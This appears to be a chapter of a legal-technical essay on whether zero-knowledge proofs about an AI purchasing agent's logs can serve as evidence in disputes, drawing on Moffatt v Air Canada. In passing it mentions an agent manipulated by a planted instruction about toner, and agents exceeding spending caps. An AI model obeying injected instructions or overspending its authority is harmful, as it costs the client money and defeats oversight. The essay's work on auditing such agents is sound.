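A judge has to be willing to consider the proof. The tribunal in Moffatt's case could accept any information it thought relevant, even if a court would have excluded it. In American federal courts, a party can authenticate copied data with a certificate based on matching hash values, without calling a witness. A log entry that matches a published root is similar enough to fit such rules easily. A proof about a whole month of log entries is harder to present, because it probably needs an expert, whose methods must be reliable.

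The parties can deal with part of this in their contract. For example, they could agree that a valid proof under a named verification key counts as evidence of compliance unless the client shows that an entry is missing or false, or that the proof system had a flaw. The client shouldn't agree to treat a valid proof as final, because it might then be bound by a false result if someone later found a missing constraint in the circuit.

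Explaining the proof may take more effort than making it. An expert would have to tell the judge what the circuit checks, where the key came from and why the root is the right one. The other side's expert would point to flaws researchers have found in audited systems. This might be worthwhile in a dispute over millions, but Moffatt received 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. An expert on proof systems would probably have charged more than that. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

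An operator with many clients can have one expert review the circuit and reuse the report in every dispute. In a small dispute over a single payment, the operator should disclose the log entry instead, because a judge needs much less help to understand a bank record and a matching hash than a zero-knowledge proof.

The opponent's right to examine the evidence raises a deeper objection, which is most serious in criminal cases. In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) consider secret software that police use to collect evidence. Revealing the software could make it useless, but defendants have a right to inspect and challenge the evidence against them, including the investigators' methods. They propose a mechanism that lets police prove claims about the software without revealing it, and a working proof of concept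 shows that this is technically possible.

A defence lawyer might answer that the important mistake could be one that nobody thought to put into the claim. The same is true of a purchasing log. A client who reads all 1,000 entries looking for a €9,000 payment may not find one, but may notice that an approved supplier belongs to the operator's director. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that narrower disclosure can make mistakes harder to find and prevent useful accidental discoveries, and that if proofs are easy to produce, people could be tempted to hide things they would otherwise have shown.

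They also point out that proofs make early choices hard to change. If the agreed test turns out to be wrong, the error may go unnoticed because nobody sees the data that would reveal it. They suggest building in alerts and opportunities to reconsider. In the purchasing agent's case, the client could have the right to reopen the rules after any unusual month.

A proof doesn't have to replace disclosure. A judge can order the operator to show the log to the client's lawyers, or to a neutral expert, and forbid them to share it. The proof is most useful before a lawsuit, because a client who accepts it may never need to sue. If the client has specific grounds for doubt, such as an invoice that doesn't match, the operator's wish for privacy is a weak reason to refuse all further inspection.

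### When the operator produces no proof

Judges can draw conclusions from a party's failure to produce evidence. The Civil Resolution Tribunal did this when it calculated Moffatt's loss. Moffatt said that an Air Canada employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 for each flight. The airline denied everything in general terms but offered no figure of its own, although it was in the best position to know. The tribunal assumed that the airline would have produced evidence of a different fare if it existed, and accepted the $380.

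This is called an adverse inference, and it applies only when a party fails to provide relevant evidence "without sufficient explanation". In Moffatt's case, it concerned only the fare. Moffatt had claimed $880, but the tribunal added taxes and charges to the $380 fares and awarded $650.88 in damages.

An operator that had promised a proof by 10 April and sent nothing would therefore need a good explanation. A documented software fault might be one, especially if the operator offered the log to an auditor in the meantime. A disagreement over the subsidiary would be another, since the operator can't prove compliance with a reading of the contract that it rejects. A judge who did draw an inference from the missing proof should limit it to the rule left unproved. If the operator proved that it kept to the limit on single payments but not to the limit on the monthly total, the missing proof is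 evidence only about the total.

What should follow is less clear when the operator never promised a proof. Bitan and colleagues consider what the existence of a mechanism like theirs might imply in cases where nobody used it. Once the police can prove a claim about secret software, a judge might ask why they offered only their word. Similarly, if most operators of purchasing agents offered monthly proofs, clients might become suspicious of one that refused. But while the tools are new and hard to use, it would be unfair to treat that refusal as evidence of overspending, because a small operator may lack the expertise to produce a proof.

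### Keeping the proof and deleting the log

An operator might want to keep only the proof. *System for Privacy-Preserving Cryptographic Auditing Using Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a technical disclosure published on 30 June, describes such a design for company security systems, which collect large amounts of sensitive data about who did what that an intruder could steal. For each permitted action, the system would store a short proof of compliance with a policy instead of the raw event. This would save space and leave less to steal.

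For a question that will never change, that may be enough. A company that only ever needs to know that people who opened a door had permission might not miss the details. The purchasing agent's operator would miss them in all six disputes:

| Dispute | What the operator could do with the log | What it could do with only the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Over-limit payment | Compare entries with the bank's records | Show the proof again |
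| Unpaid order | Open the entry for that payment | Nothing |
| Unsuitable goods | Show the order and the messages, if the log contains them | Nothing |
| Manipulated agent | Look for the message that caused the purchase, if the log contains it | Nothing |
| Subsidiary | Prove how much the agent paid it | Nothing |
| Cap of €3,000 instead of €5,000 | Prove whether the agent also obeyed the lower cap | Show only that no payment exceeded €5,000 |

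The published root wouldn't help, because nobody can open it without the entries and salts. Deleting the log also destroys evidence that might have supported the operator. If the operator deleted the log after the client complained, a judge could well assume that its entries would have hurt the operator's case.

The ledger in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* has a milder version of this problem, because it stores only hashes. Anyone who wants to find the planted instruction about toner must get the original messages elsewhere, so one of the parties has to keep them.

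The worry behind proof-only storage is still reasonable, because someone could steal a log at any time during the years an operator keeps it. To reduce this risk, the operator can encrypt old logs and split the key with an outside custodian, so that neither can read them alone. It can leave out details that no foreseeable dispute would need, such as the names of employees who unpacked a delivery. It can also delete each month's log once the legal deadline for claims has passed (six years for an ordinary contract in England), unless another law requires it to keep the log longer.

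### Proofs that convince only one person

A proof can also be useless in court if it is designed to convince only one party. An ordinary zk-SNARK is transferable, meaning that anyone with the verification key and the public inputs can check it, so the client can pass the March proof on to an insurer, an arbitrator or a judge. By contrast, the proofs about agents' outputs in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* are designated-verifier proofs, which convince only one chosen auditor.

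One common way to make such a proof is for the operator to prove that either the log obeyed the rules or the maker of the proof knows the auditor's secret key. The auditor has kept that key private, so it can conclude that the log obeyed the rules. But a judge can't rule out that the auditor used the key to make the proof, which it could do even if the log broke the rules. In a designated-verifier SNARK, checking the proof normally requires a secret held by the auditor, so the judge couldn't check it without the auditor's help.

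The proof is deliberately non-transferable, so an auditor who leaks it to the operator's competitor cannot show that it is real. If it were transferable, the competitor could learn for certain that the operator spent at most €400,000 in March.

The value of a designated-verifier proof as evidence in a dispute depends on who presents it. If the circuit can also output "broken", the client, as designated verifier, could show a judge a proof that the agent exceeded its cap, but that proof would be worthless because the client could have forged it. If the operator presents a proof designated for an auditor that it pays, the judge may suspect that the two worked together to forge it. A proof designated for the client is somewhat better evidence for the operator, since a client who is suing had no reason to forge a proof in the operator's favour. But the client could refuse to help check the proof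 or say that someone had stolen its key.

A signature can fill part of this gap. If the client signs a statement in April saying it checked and accepted the March proof, the operator can show that statement to anyone. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* also has both parties sign the records of their interactions, and an outsider can check those signatures without a secret key. In court, those signed records would be more useful than the designated-verifier proof.

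The contract could also provide for both types of proof. The operator would send designated-verifier proofs every month and make a transferable one about the same root if a dispute reached an arbitrator or a court. It could make the transferable proof only if it had kept the entries and their salts.
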